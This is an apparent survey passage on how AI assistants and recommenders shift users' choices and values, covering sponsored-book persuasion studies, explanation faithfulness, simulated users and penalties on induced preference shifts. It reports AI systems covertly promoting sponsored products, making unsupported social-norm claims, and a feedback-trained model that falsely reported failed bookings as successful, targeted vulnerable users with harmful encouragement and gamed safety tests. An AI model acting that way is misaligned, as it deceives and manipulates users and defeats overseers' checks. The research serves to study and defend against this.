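The keep-or-cash test measures how much people wanted the book they had chosen. Participants could keep it or exchange it for a $1 bonus, and the share who kept it did not differ significantly between the five versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistants created genuine conviction, because people who had merely given in to pressure would have taken the money. That conclusion may be too generous, since nearly two thirds of all participants gave up their book for a dollar, although books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. Most choices involved little commitment, with or without persuasion. The percentages also combine people who followed the assistant's promotion with people who resisted it.

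The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books had been sponsored and let participants decide again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the persuasion versions. That is a bigger change than it sounds, because few had kept their book in the first place. With unlabelled, open-ended persuasion, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept it, or about one in six, now took the cash, while 5 people switched the other way. Those who switched to cash may have come to doubt the book or resented the deception. Those who still kept it may have acquired a real taste for it, or may not have cared that it was sponsored.

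### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

The assistants' descriptions also served as explanations of why a reader should take a particular book. Recommender researchers have long expected explanations to do several things at once. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026) cites a well-known list of seven goals, which include making the system's reasoning transparent, helping people choose well and persuading them to consider an item. An explanation can persuade someone without making the system's reasoning transparent.

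Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, describe faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation corresponds to the variables that actually affected a system's output. An explanation can convince people without being faithful. In their interviews with nine doctors and five teachers, one doctor could think of no particular action to take after learning which variables affected an AI system's advice, but expected to trust the application more. That extra trust would be justified only if the list of variables were accurate. Language models make the problem more pressing because they can write a plausible reason for an item that another component has already picked. Halimeh and colleagues note that users typically prefer such after-the-fact explanations, even though these need not reflect how the system arrived at its recommendation.

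One way to test faithfulness is to remove or change the stated reason and see whether the recommendation changes. The recommender that Halimeh and colleagues built is simple enough to show this by hand. It gives an item $i$ a score for user $u$ by adding up the weights of the features that match the user's wishes:

$$\text{score}(i \mid u) = \sum_{f} w_f \cdot \mathbb{I}[x_{i,f} = u_f],$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the item's value for feature $f$ matches what the user wants and 0 otherwise. The user's three most important features have weights of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. Suppose someone ranks a pool first, Wi-Fi second and a restaurant third. A hotel with a pool and Wi-Fi scores 1.8, and a rival with Wi-Fi and a restaurant scores 1.4. If the explanation for the winning hotel mentions its pool, we can delete the pool from its entry. Its score falls to 0.8 and the rival wins, so the explanation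 was faithful.

One of the study's explanations also said that a hotel was recommended for its Green Key certification, an environmental award. The scoring formula does not include certification, so removing it would leave the hotel's score at 1.8. The certification affected which hotels people saw only because the researchers reserved two of the four places for greener options. Although the hotel did have the award, the explanation was a poor account of why it scored well.

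For a language-model agent there is no such formula to inspect, and the same request may produce different answers. Ana's agent would need repeated trials:

1. Run her request 100 times and record how often a particular coat comes first and what reasons the agent gives.
2. Remove only the stated reason, for example by deleting "hates waste" from her profile, and run the request another 100 times.
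3. Put that entry back, change something the agent did not mention, such as the seller's commission, and run the request again.

Suppose the coat comes first 80 times at the start. If it still comes first 78 times after "hates waste" is removed, that entry had almost no effect. If it comes first only 30 times after the commission is removed, the explanation left out an important reason.

The book experiments tested, on a large scale, how an unstated reason affected the assistant's descriptions. The experiments assigned sponsors to books at random, so any consistent difference between the descriptions of sponsored and other books must have come from the sponsorship and the instructions attached to it. A reader who saw a novel called a masterpiece would assume it had earned the praise, but the assistant would have praised another of the same five books if that one had been sponsored instead.

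These tests can still mislead. If an agent ranks a coat first because it is durable and easy to mend, removing either quality alone may change nothing, even though both are real reasons. Testers therefore need to remove reasons in combination as well. They should also avoid creating absurd products, such as a luxury coat at the price of a T-shirt, because an agent may treat these unusually. And an agent can pass the test after steering the user. Ana's agent could faithfully report that it chose a coat because she meets clients, even if the agent was the one that brought up work.

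### Explanations written to promote greener choices

Explanations can also steer people towards goals many of them would endorse. Halimeh and colleagues ran two randomised studies, one on instant coffee with 262 people and one on hotels with 267. Participants ranked the features they wanted, then saw four items that matched those preferences about equally well. Two had a verified environmental attribute, such as recyclable packaging or an environmental certificate. Participants then picked the item they would consider buying or booking in real life.

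Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a two-sentence explanation for every item. The four versions of the study differed in what it wrote about the greener items:

| Explanation | What it added | Chose a greener item | Odds ratio against preferences only (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | Nothing about the environment | 51% | – |
| Plain disclosure | The attribute by name | 54% | 1.08 (0.66 to 1.77) |
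| Framing | A benefit, such as less landfill waste | 69% | 2.39 (1.43 to 3.99) |
| Social norm | A statement that many other customers had chosen the item for this attribute | 67% | 1.89 (1.14 to 3.15) |

The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds were about 1.0 with preferences only and 2.2 with framing, and the odds ratio compares the two after adjusting for differences between participants. Framing and social norms were also more effective than plain disclosure. People found the choice easier with either one, especially framing.

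The greener items in the plain-disclosure version also carried a visual badge, yet the badge and the plain sentence together did not detectably change what people chose. Participants did rate the explanations as more helpful for choosing and more effective at conveying sustainability, so disclosure would have seemed to work judging by those ratings alone. The null result is uncertain, though, because the interval includes a rise from 51% to about 65%.

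The versions did not differ detectably in how clear people found the explanations or how satisfied they were with their choice. The effects on choice also did not differ detectably between coffee and hotels, but each version had only about 65 people per product, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. The preferences-only version had no badge, so comparisons with it don't isolate the effect of framing. In a pilot, text without a badge had markedly weaker effects, so framing alone might have smaller effects than those reported here.

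The social-norm explanations have an accuracy problem. The model was instructed to make a concrete observation about what similar customers had done, but the prompt supplied only the user's preferences and the item's attributes, with no data on other customers. Halimeh and colleagues checked the environmental claims and found that 99.2% matched the item's verified attribute, but that check did not establish whether "many guests" had really chosen a hotel for its certificate. A shop that copied the method would need sales data to support such sentences, or it would be persuading people with invented facts.

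As with the books, these are changes in choice, and the choices were hypothetical, with prices and brands hidden. Participants who cared more about nature picked greener items more often, and the effect of the explanations remained after the researchers adjusted for this. But participants answered the questions about nature after choosing, so the explanations could already have affected their answers. Comparing those answers between the four versions would roughly test whether the explanations also changed stated values.

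### Do labels protect people?

Labels and a warning made promotion easier to notice in the book experiments, raising detection accuracy from 17.9% to 35.1%. Salvi and colleagues had predicted that the share of participants choosing a sponsored book would fall, but they could not confirm this. The share was 5.7 points lower, with an interval from a 15.2-point fall to a 3.8-point rise.

Labels may still have an effect. The labelled and unlabelled versions ran about two weeks apart, so the comparison is weaker than one between people randomly assigned to the two versions at the same time. With 400 people per version, the experiments could reliably detect differences of about 10 points. Confirming a difference of 5.7 points would take nearly 1,200 people per version.

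The results also varied by model, which is another reason for caution. With labels, the share of people choosing a sponsored book was 3 to 14 percentage points lower for four of the models but 12 points higher for GPT-5.2. Perhaps GPT-5.2 promoted books less readily when it had to hide the promotion. The difference may also be noise, since only about 80 people used each model in each version.

Despite these doubts, the evidence still counts against relying on labels. If labels had fully protected people, the share choosing a sponsored book would have dropped by about 41 points, to the 20% expected by chance. Even at the most favourable end of the interval, the share is still 46%. Because the sponsored books were picked at random, readers' good judgement cannot easily explain why more than half of them chose one, although any individual could consider the label and still sensibly want the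 book.

A label gives people a reason to discount the praise for one product, but it does not reveal what the assistant left out about the others. In the labelled version, the descriptions of sponsored books were still 64 words longer on average, and the assistants used nearly the same tactics as without labels. Sometimes they presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. If Ana sees "Sponsored" beside a coat, she can be more sceptical about it, but she still will not learn that the coat below it is easier to mend. A product label also does not help against earlier steering through the agent's questions.

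Defenders of transparency can reply that a small label and a general warning are weak forms of it. The debriefing, which named the sponsored books and explained the experiment's purpose, offers some support for this. People who had already seen labels gave up their books at about the same rate as people who had not, so the debriefing evidently added something to the labels. However, it came after participants had chosen, and they could only swap their book for a dollar, not for another book. It also told them that they had been in a study of manipulation, which a shop's disclosure would not do.

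Halimeh and colleagues cite evidence from 2018 that nudges can remain effective when their designers openly disclose them. This suggests that a system promoting greener choices could disclose its nudges and lose little of their effect, but also that disclosure may not protect shoppers from sponsors' nudges. Halimeh and colleagues leave open whether nudges inside explanations would also remain effective once disclosed, and neither their studies nor the book experiments varied the timing or specificity of the disclosure.

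A direct test would assign people by lot, over the same period, to one of four versions of a persuasive assistant:

- no disclosure;
- an ordinary "Sponsored" label;
- a statement just before the purchase that a seller is paying and that the assistant has instructions to favour this product;
- the same statement, together with neutral descriptions of equal length for every option.

Mansi and colleagues recommend that developers specify what they expect users to do with each piece of information in an explanation, then check whether users do it. Here, users would be expected to reconsider the alternatives. If the specific statement alone brought the share of sponsored choices close to 20%, the labels' main weakness would have been their timing and wording. If the share fell that far only with the neutral descriptions, shoppers would need protection from the assistant's one-sided text, and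 Salvi and colleagues' proposal to separate recommendation from commercial objectives would look more promising than any label.

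## What simulated users can and cannot show

The disclosure test proposed above would need hundreds of shoppers for each version of the assistant, and some of them would buy products because a developer had told the assistant to promote those products. Simulated shoppers cost less and have no money to lose. If they also changed their minds the way people do, developers could measure an assistant's influence before releasing it.

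### One round of a simulation

Agent4Rec, a film-recommendation simulator from 2024, is a good example of the basic design. As Lin and colleagues describe its parts, one round works roughly like this:

1. The simulator builds a profile from a real person's film ratings. It computes three traits: activity (how much the person browses), conformity (how closely their ratings follow other people's) and diversity (how varied their choices are). A language model adds a written summary of their tastes.
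2. It sets up a factual memory of what the simulated user has watched and rated, and an emotional memory of states such as satisfaction and fatigue.
3. A recommender shows the simulated user a page of films.
4. The language model picks films to watch, rates them and describes its reaction. It then opens the next page or leaves.
5. The simulator adds all this to memory before the next page appears.

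Only the text in the simulated user's memory changes between pages. The language model's parameters stay the same, so the simulated user's taste changes only if the model infers a change from that text.

RecAgent, another early simulator, also lets simulated users chat with each other and broadcast messages. In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026), Bougie, Marconi and colleagues present ContextSim, which generates a daily schedule for each simulated user and uses it to set the time, place, mood, goal and budget for each visit to the recommender. They also trained a small language model to explain why real users had acted as they did. In real film data, the click-through rate was 0.35 in the evening and 0.11 in the morning. ContextSim produced rates of 0.37 and 0.16, while Agent4Rec produced 0.25 at all times of day.

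Lin and colleagues propose four criteria for comparing simulators.

| Criterion | What it asks | A test with a simulated Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Does the simulator match real distributions and causal responses? | Does a question about client meetings change her priorities as much as it would change Ana's? |
| Controllability | Can developers set demographics, noise and drift? | Can they make her care less about waste without changing anything else? |
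| Observability | Does it give reasons as well as clicks? | Does she explain why she rejected the cheaper coat? |
| Calibration | Do its actions reflect real behaviour? | Does she leave without buying as often as real customers do? |

Developers can control and observe simulated users, which is useful but can mislead them. If they make a simulated user's interests drift by changing how quickly its memory fades, the drift they observe is partly a result of that setting. The reasons a simulator gives may also have little to do with its choices. When Bougie and colleagues removed the training on explanations, the share of steps that a judge model found coherent with the user's profile and context fell from 84.1% to 46.4%, but accuracy at recognising which films the real person had chosen barely changed, from 82.4% to 81.2%.

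### Why matching past clicks is not enough

Fidelity includes causal responses, and past behaviour may contain no information about them. Suppose Ana's choices depend on $w_t$, the weight she gives to looking smart. One simulator treats this weight as fixed. Another uses the rule

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + k\,m_t,$$

where $m_t$ is the number of times an agent mentions client meetings and $k$ is how far each mention moves her. If the shop's logs come from an ordinary ranked list, $m_t$ is always zero, and both simulators fit the logs equally well whatever the value of $k$. But $k$ is the influence that researchers want to measure. More logs of the same kind would not help. They need data in which $m_t$ varies, preferably because an experimenter varied it.

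A language model simulating a user in effect sets its own value of $k$, based on what it has learned about how people react. That value may be accurate, but checking the model against past clicks does not test it.

### A trait that leaks into preferences

One way to test a simulator is to change one trait and see what else changes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with Agent4Rec and a later simulator, SimUSER, in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*. They switched simulated users from low to high activity and kept their tastes the same. Activity is supposed to affect only how long someone browses. Each user could see up to five pages of four items, with the best matches first, so a choosy user should have stopped browsing as the matches got worse.

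| Agent4Rec, films | Activity | Pages viewed | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the items match the user's taste | Low | 1.00 | 3.18 |
| | High | 3.10 | 7.44 |
| One item in ten matches | Low | 1.00 | 3.06 |
| | High | 3.89 | 6.51 |

In one simulator, highly active users were twice as satisfied with a list that mostly missed their taste as inactive users were with a much better one. Even on the same page, highly active users picked items less similar to their profiles than inactive users did. Raising conformity or diversity changed satisfaction by less than 0.2 points. A developer who tested two recommenders on groups with different activity levels could therefore mistake a difference between the groups for a difference between the recommenders.

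Kim and colleagues point out that real people show the opposite pattern, with more active users giving lower average ratings. The rank correlation was clear for films (−0.366) and very slight for CDs (−0.069). This is weaker evidence than their experiment because it compares different people rather than following one person who becomes more active. Someone who has rated hundreds of films may also have run out of good ones, but the comparison still gives no reason to think the simulators were right.

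Their remedy is to give the simulator a standard for page quality. It calculates how often a user's favourite categories appeared in their past choices, then labels each new page as above, at or below that standard. Simulated users must leave after two pages in a row below the standard, however active they are. This reduced both the excess browsing and the inflated satisfaction, but the rules encode the researchers' idea of sensible behaviour and correct only the flaw they already knew about. If a simulator's value scores rose whenever its profile mentioned a well-paid job, for example, someone would have to find that separately.

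Asking whether simulated users seem human would not reveal such leaks. Before the remedy, GPT-4o rated SimUSER 4.26 out of 5 for human-likeness on films, even though SimUSER's satisfaction scores depended heavily on activity.

### Simulated results against real A/B tests

Bougie and colleagues tested ContextSim and other simulators against a more demanding standard, the outcomes of 55 past A/B tests on a large food-recommendation platform. An A/B test assigns users to different versions of a system and compares the results. They created a simulated counterpart for each real user, using only information from before the test, and ran the competing recommendation strategies on these simulated users. Across the tests, page visits by ContextSim's simulated users correlated more closely with the real figures than page visits in the other simulators did.

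These were real outcomes that the simulator had not seen, which makes the result much better evidence than a match with past ratings. However, the researchers used Spearman's correlation, which compares only rank order. If three strategies produced 4, 5 and 6 page visits and a simulator predicted 10, 20 and 90, the correlation would be a perfect 1. Page visits were also very sensitive to activity in Kim and colleagues' tests, so a simulator could score well by identifying which groups had always browsed a lot, without predicting what a new strategy would change. Correlating the differences between strategies within each test would better test whether it can predict those changes.

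A simulator can also get totals roughly right without predicting individuals accurately. On a dataset of real shopping sessions, ContextSim predicted a person's exact next action 35.4% of the time, compared with 23.1% for Agent4Rec. The A/B tests measured engagement, not what users said mattered to them. Bougie and colleagues acknowledge that longer-term uses may require a component that models changing preferences, especially if developers use the simulator to optimise systems that influence people over time.

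### Value drift in agent societies

Simulations that do measure values have a problem before any influence begins. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) based 1,238 agents on real respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Each agent had demographic details, a communication style and a position on two dimensions, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival values (an emphasis on economic and physical security) to self-expression. The agents debated topics such as retirement age and automation in shops, and stored a summary of each conversation, including its estimated effect on their values.

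A judge model assessed which values the agents expressed. On the strict measure, which requires an agent to lean clearly towards its assigned values, the results were:

| | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed their assigned values in the first two conversations | 44.2% | 44.6% | 32.1% |
| Drifted from how they started | 1.9% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Ended up traditional and survival-oriented (10.3% assigned) | 18.4% | 37.2% | 39.2% |
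| Ended up balanced on both dimensions (19.8% assigned) | 13.0% | 7.7% | 6.6% |

Atif and colleagues found that individual agents rarely drifted, yet the population ended up with a very different mix of values from the one assigned. Both can be true because the researchers measured drift from each agent's first two conversations, but measured the population's change from the assigned profiles. Suppose 20 out of 100 agents are assigned balanced values, but 12 of those 20 argue for survival values from their first message onward. The balanced group would shrink from 20 to 8 even though none of the 12 had drifted.

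The drift figures may also be somewhat low. Atif and colleagues compared each agent's first two conversations with its whole history, which includes those two. Agents averaged about six conversations, so the first two made up roughly a third of the history and could have masked a late change.

Atif and colleagues note that low drift is consistent with the stability of human values in long-term studies, but an agent that ignored its profile and argued in the model's usual way would also be stable. Agents with a persuasive style had about three to five times the odds of missing their assigned values. In a test with 82 agents, removing the demographic details raised the share expressing their assigned values to 71.0% for GPT-4o and 68.3% for Gemini. Part of this improvement may be due to the sample, which covered every combination of values evenly and so had a smaller share of agents balanced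 on both dimensions than the larger sample did.

An experiment cannot show whether a shopping agent would make a simulated user care less about waste if that user didn't care about it to begin with. Researchers therefore need to check simulated users' values before the agent says anything, just as they would give human participants a questionnaire at the start.

### Steering the assistant and the user separately

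Either the simulated user or the assistant can start a shift in a conversation. To distinguish these cases, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (*Model vs. User*, 2026) had one language model play an assistant and another play a user for ten turns. They steered each towards one side of a trade-off between two of Schwartz's values: self-direction against security, or universalism against power. They steered the assistant either with written instructions or by adding a vector to its internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They also used a version of each method that adapted during the conversation.

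The outcome was the assistant's relative leaning at turn $t$,

$$A_t = z_t^{a} - z_t^{b},$$

where $z_t^{a}$ and $z_t^{b}$ are standardised scores for the two values. A linear probe, a simple formula trained on texts with value labels, calculated the scores from the assistant's activations.

Without steering, all three assistant models leaned towards self-direction and universalism. When only the user pushed for a value, the assistant tended to follow. When the user and assistant pushed for opposing values, the value the assistant favoured without steering prevailed on average in 39 of 48 combinations of model, steering method, trade-off and direction. Whether the assistant or the user promoted that value made little difference.

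The effect of written instructions sometimes faded early, which was not visible in the averages. When the model Qwen3-14B had written instructions to favour self-direction and the user pushed for security, it scored 2.10 on its first turn but only 0.1 to 0.4 from the second turn onwards. A developer who tested only the first reply would have greatly overestimated the effect of the instructions. Adding vectors to the activations made the assistant less likely to revert to its usual leaning when both sides pushed against it, but adding them in some directions made the text repeat in loops.

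The experiment shows whose values the assistant expresses, but not whether it changes the user's values. The simulated user was told to keep pushing for one value, and nobody measured whether its position changed. Liscio and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about real users. These assistants favoured universalism over power, but people in *Deflecting the Value Compass* moved towards self-enhancement, which includes power, after talking to a chatbot. The studies used different models and measures, so their results do not contradict each other, but the values an assistant favours may be a poor predictor of how its users' values will change.

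### Feedback loops without a reacting user

*EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) examined what happens when a recommender learns from its own suggestions. It divided real user histories into five periods. In each period, the simulation gave each user as many items as they had really consumed, with a fraction $\alpha$ coming from the recommender and the rest from the user's real history. The recommender then retrained on the enlarged history before the next period.

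Early errors persisted. A language model that wrote user profiles from film histories got the occupation wrong for 93% of users, and its error rate stayed above 93% in later rounds. It described many users as film critics, an occupation not in the dataset. Popular items generally became more overexposed over the five periods.

In a recommender that used a language model to choose items directly, the distance between two groups of users in the system's internal representation grew from 3.73 to 9.29. A conventional recommender showed much weaker separation or none. The two groups had watched fairly similar kinds of film, so the separation probably did not reflect their tastes. For 86–92% of users, the item that received most of the model's attention was one the system had added, when all new items were recommendations. This share fell to 45–65% when half the items came from real behaviour.

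The simulated users accepted every recommendation and had no opinions to change, so Park and colleagues isolated what the loop does to a system's data and its picture of users. The growing distance between groups is therefore not evidence that people became polarised. It does suggest how "cares about a professional image" could come to dominate Ana's profile even if her own priorities stayed the same.

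### Validating a simulator against people

None of these simulation studies gave people and simulated users the same intervention and compared how far their stated values moved. The experiment in *Deflecting the Value Compass* would be a good standard for such a comparison, since it has a fixed-text baseline and measured values again one task later. A validation could follow these steps:

1. Create simulated participants from information collected before the conversation, and check that their first questionnaire answers match those of the real people.
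2. Give them the same dilemmas, conversations, baseline text and questionnaire blocks as the human participants, in the same order.
3. Compare the direction of the shift, its size and how quickly it fades.
4. Repeat everything with several underlying models playing the participants, including models from companies that did not make the assistant.
5. Test the simulator on another human experiment that nobody used to adjust it. An unpublished one is best, because a language model may have read the published results.

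The simulator results in this table are invented, but the human results come from the experiment.

| | Shift in personal focus after the chat | One task later | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +0.31 to +0.43 | −0.06 to +0.08 | |
| Simulator using model A | +0.40 | +0.38 | Right size, but no fading |
| Simulator using model B | +1.10 | +0.05 | Fades, but far too large |
| Simulator using model C | −0.20 | 0.00 | Wrong direction |

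Model A's failure is likely because a language model that still has the earlier conversation in its input can consult every word of it, whereas people forget. Developers could delete the conversation after each task, but then they would have set the fading by hand. The second experiment, with persuasive chats about immoral acts, would expose this because those chats changed people's judgements for at least two weeks. A good simulator has to reproduce both the shift that faded and the one that lasted.

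Adding more simulated users does not solve the problem. For a comparison of two groups of $n$ people,

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{n},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of individual changes. Using the earlier noise estimate of 0.58, random error is about 0.12 points with 50 participants per group and about 0.012 with 5,000. But if the model overstates influence by 0.3 points, the estimate will still be about 0.3 too high, only with a misleadingly narrow interval around it.

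Varying the model shows this uncertainty better. If five models predict shifts between 0.1 and 0.9, developers know not to trust any one of them. Agreement between models is less informative, because they learn from similar text and can share errors. For example, all three models in Atif and colleagues' study moved the population towards traditional and survival values, away from the profiles the researchers had assigned.

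### Which uses survive

Simulated users can reveal an agent's faults without faithfully modelling how people change, because they only have to produce a conversation in which the fault appears. If an agent recommends a product that doesn't exist, or never asks about the attribute that favours a sponsor's rival, developers can confirm the fault from the transcript. They cannot infer from simulations how often real customers would encounter such faults, and finding none does not prove that an agent is safe.

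Developers can also reasonably use simulated users to rank designs for human trials, because they need only a rough order and people then test the result. Bougie and colleagues provide some evidence that this works for engagement. They used ContextSim to choose settings for a recommender and then deployed them. The average viewing ratio was 0.589, compared with 0.521 for the original settings and 0.535 for settings chosen by a standard accuracy measure. A team with twenty ways of wording a comparison page could use simulated shoppers to select four for a trial. It should also include one low-ranked version to check the simulator's ranking.

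Simulated users can't reliably show how much real users' values will change. A simulator that perfectly reproduced a ten-minute conversation would still be untested on a year of shopping, and none of the human experiments above measured values for long enough to check it. For example, a simulated Ana may still hate waste after a hundred purchases when the real Ana no longer does.

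## Predicting and penalising preference shifts before deployment

Developers can use logs of how users behaved under earlier recommenders to estimate how much users' preferences change, rather than rely on a prompted language model's guess. They can then train a new recommender to avoid changes they have no reason to trust. This matters most for systems that optimise over many interactions, because such a system can score higher on its objective by changing users' preferences than by satisfying the ones they already have.

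### When changing the user pays

Suppose a video app shows Ana item A or item B in each of ten rounds. Item A always yields 0.6 units of engagement. Item B yields 0.5 at first, but Ana's taste for it grows, so each showing raises the next one's yield by 0.1, up to 0.9.

A short-sighted, or myopic, system considers only the current round. It compares 0.6 with 0.5, shows A, and faces the same comparison next time, so it earns 10 × 0.6 = 6.0. A long-horizon system maximises the total and shows B every time:

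$$0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 6 \times 0.9 = 8.0.$$

B only catches up with A after three rounds, so a system that planned only two rounds ahead would still choose A. The system would earn 8.0 whether B was string quartets or conspiracy theories, so the engagement figures don't show whether the change was good for Ana.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why real platforms might have the same incentive. A platform may have more content for some tastes than for others, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning (RL) to train recommenders for long-term engagement. RL learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time.

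### How the idea developed

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named the general problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. A recommender can cause one by driving away users who are hard to predict, or by changing what the remaining users want. Short-sighted training is meant to hide the incentive to cause such shifts, since it rewards the algorithm only for immediate results.

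The incentive can return through the process that selects learners. Krueger and colleagues studied population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. If a company trained ten short-sighted recommenders on Ana's two items and copied whichever had earned most after ten rounds, one that happened to favour B would win by 8.0 to 6.0, even though none of the ten had planned ahead. In a simulated news recommender, this kind of selection made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. The researchers had built this drift into the simulated users, so the experiment tests how selection affects recommenders but not how easily people change.

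*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) applied the idea to political content. It defines user tampering as a recommender manipulating a user's opinions through its suggestions, as part of a policy for maximising long-term engagement. The paper's causal model includes opinions that the platform cannot observe. In one example, two students click on the same three articles about student politics, one because they are interested in politics and the other because their friends appear in the photos. The platform has identical records for both, yet they will respond differently to an article on national politics. In a simulation, a standard RL algorithm consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, which made its later ones more successful.

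Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) extended work on this problem to language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on approval ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds it learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded and to encourage substance abuse in users who wanted encouragement. When only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to recognise them and behaved normally with everyone else. Adding safety data to the training changed its behaviour little but improved its scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. These experiments concerned approval more than lasting preferences, and the researchers chose which behaviour the simulated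 users would reward.

### Models of how preferences move

More recent theoretical work shows that preferences can shift even when a recommender treats them as fixed and so cannot plan to change them. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analysed a contextual bandit, an algorithm that mostly recommends what has worked so far and occasionally tries something else. In the model, users' preferences move towards whatever the algorithm recommends. The paper derived equations for the average long-run behaviour of the algorithm and its users together. Under certain conditions the algorithm still learned what the population preferred, but algorithms that tried alternatives less often could polarise their users.

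Such results depend on the assumed rule for how people change. For an opinion $u_t$ between −1 and 1, a simple rule is

$$u_{t+1} = u_t + \eta\,(x_t - u_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the position of the recommended article and $\eta$ is how strongly it attracts the reader. If Ana's opinion is 0.2 and $\eta$ is 0.1, an opposing article at −0.5 moves her to 0.13. Other models that Lankireddy and colleagues review assume biased assimilation, in which people accept content that fits their beliefs and reject content that doesn't. The same article might then leave Ana's opinion unchanged or harden it. A developer who picked the wrong rule could try to moderate people's opinions and end up entrenching them.

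### Estimating the movement from logs

Carroll and colleagues avoid choosing such a rule by training a neural network to infer the movement from past behaviour. Their method has four steps:

1. **Represent the hidden preferences.** A user's preferences at time $t$ are a list of numbers, $u_t$, one for each feature of an item. The value of an item $x$ to the user is $x \cdot u_t$, which multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results.
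2. **Assume a choice model.** This is a formula for how preferences lead to choices. At each step the user picks one item from a slate, $s_t$, the list that the recommender shows.
3. **Train the network on logged slates and choices.** The network reads a user's history and outputs a probability distribution over $u_{t+1}$. The choice model converts this into a prediction of the next choice, and training adjusts the network until the choices people really made become likely. The network never sees a preference.
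4. **Roll out the new policy.** The new recommender, $\pi'$, produces a slate for the simulated user. The model draws a choice, adds the slate and choice to the history, and estimates the preferences again. Repeating this many times gives an average forecast of how preferences would evolve.

The choice model is a standard one from economics, the conditional logit:

$$P(x \mid s_t, u_t) = \frac{e^{\beta\, x \cdot u_t}}{\sum_{x' \in s_t} e^{\beta\, x' \cdot u_t}}.$$

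The number $\beta$ sets how consistently people pick what they value most. If Ana values one coat at 0.9 and another at 0.4, she picks the first 62% of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and 88% of the time when it is 4.

An existing recommender may already have changed its users' preferences, and a forecast that starts today would miss any such change. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained additional networks to estimate a user's initial preferences from their later choices, then predict how those preferences would have developed if the platform had used a different recommender from the beginning.

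The researchers tested the method on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle, starting at around 130 degrees. They made users choose more consistently when their preferences were near 80 degrees, and especially near 270 degrees, so moving them there could raise engagement. The network learned from 7,500 histories of ten steps each. Its estimates on held-out histories were nearly as good as exact calculations using the true rules of preference change. It could also roughly predict how the population would drift under a random recommender, although none of the logs came from one. This was a fairly easy test, because half of the logs came from a policy that showed the same slates as the random recommender 80% of the time.

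### Safe shifts and distance from them

A forecast leaves open which changes are acceptable. Instead of defining good and bad changes, Carroll and colleagues list a few that they consider unproblematic, called safe shifts, and measure how far a recommender's effects depart from them. They propose two:

- **Initial preferences.** The user's preferences stay at $u_0$. Carroll and colleagues call this very crude, since people's tastes change without any recommender.
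- **Natural preference shifts.** The user's preferences change as they would under a recommender that shows random items. Ideally, the comparison would be with someone who could see and consider the whole catalogue, but nobody has data on such a person.

The distance from a safe shift is

$$D(u^{\pi}, u^{\text{safe}}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t^{\pi} - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right],$$

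where $x_t$ is the item the user picked under the recommender $\pi$. The first term is what the item is worth to the user as that recommender has changed them. The second is what the same item would have been worth to them after the safe shift. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the possible outcomes.

| Round | Value under the recommender's preferences | Value under the safe preferences | Difference |
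|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Total | 2.25 | 1.43 | 0.82 |

In this invented example, the user enjoys each choice more than the last, but would have enjoyed each one a little less without the recommender's influence.

$D$ can miss some preference shifts. It covers only items that users pick, so it might not change if Ana lost her taste for documentaries after the app stopped showing them. Positive and negative differences can also cancel out. Averages over users hide harm that is concentrated in a few of them. A system like the one Williams and colleagues trained might shift 2% of users by 3.0 and nobody else, and the average would be only 0.06. Developers should therefore look at how $D$ varies between users as well as its mean.

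### The penalised objective

To use the distance in training, Carroll and colleagues subtract it from engagement:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t^{\pi}\right] - \nu_1 D(u^{\pi}, u_0) - \nu_2 D(u^{\pi}, u^{\text{rnd}}),$$

where $u^{\text{rnd}}$ stands for preferences under the random recommender and $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set the strength of the two penalties. Substituting the definition of $D$ gives

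$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(1 - \nu_1 - \nu_2)\, x_t \cdot u_t^{\pi} + \nu_1\, x_t \cdot u_0 + \nu_2\, x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{rnd}}\right].$$

The recommender thus has to please three versions of the user: the one it produces, the one who first arrived, and the one who would have developed under random recommendations. The experiments weighted all three equally, which corresponds to $\nu_1 = \nu_2 = 1/3$. (One printed algorithm in the paper's appendix adds the distance instead of subtracting it, which would reward the shifts. The derivation subtracts it.)

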